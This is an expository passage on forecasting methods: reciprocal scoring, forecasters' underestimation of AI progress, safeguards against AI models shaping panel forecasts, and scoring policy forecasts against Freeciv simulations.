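Forecasters sometimes share errors on important questions. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and in September it solved one. If they had graded one another by reciprocal scoring, they would all have done well, even though the forecast's Brier score was 0.90, close to the worst possible.

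In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose reciprocal scoring as a supplement to scoring against events, for questions that are hard to score objectively. They argue that even modest improvements over one to five years could save many lives. Organisers who use reciprocal scoring this way can add safeguards by choosing panel members for their record on questions that events have settled, collecting their forecasts before anyone consults a model, and keeping at least one panel away from AI. Agreement between panels before that point is some evidence of accuracy, but agreement that appears only after they consult a model may reflect the model's influence.

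Researchers can also study the effects of a policy in a simulated world, where they can observe the answer. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is doing this with Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it many times to see how often each outcome follows. They can then score forecasts of the decision's effects against these results, without asking another forecaster or a model.
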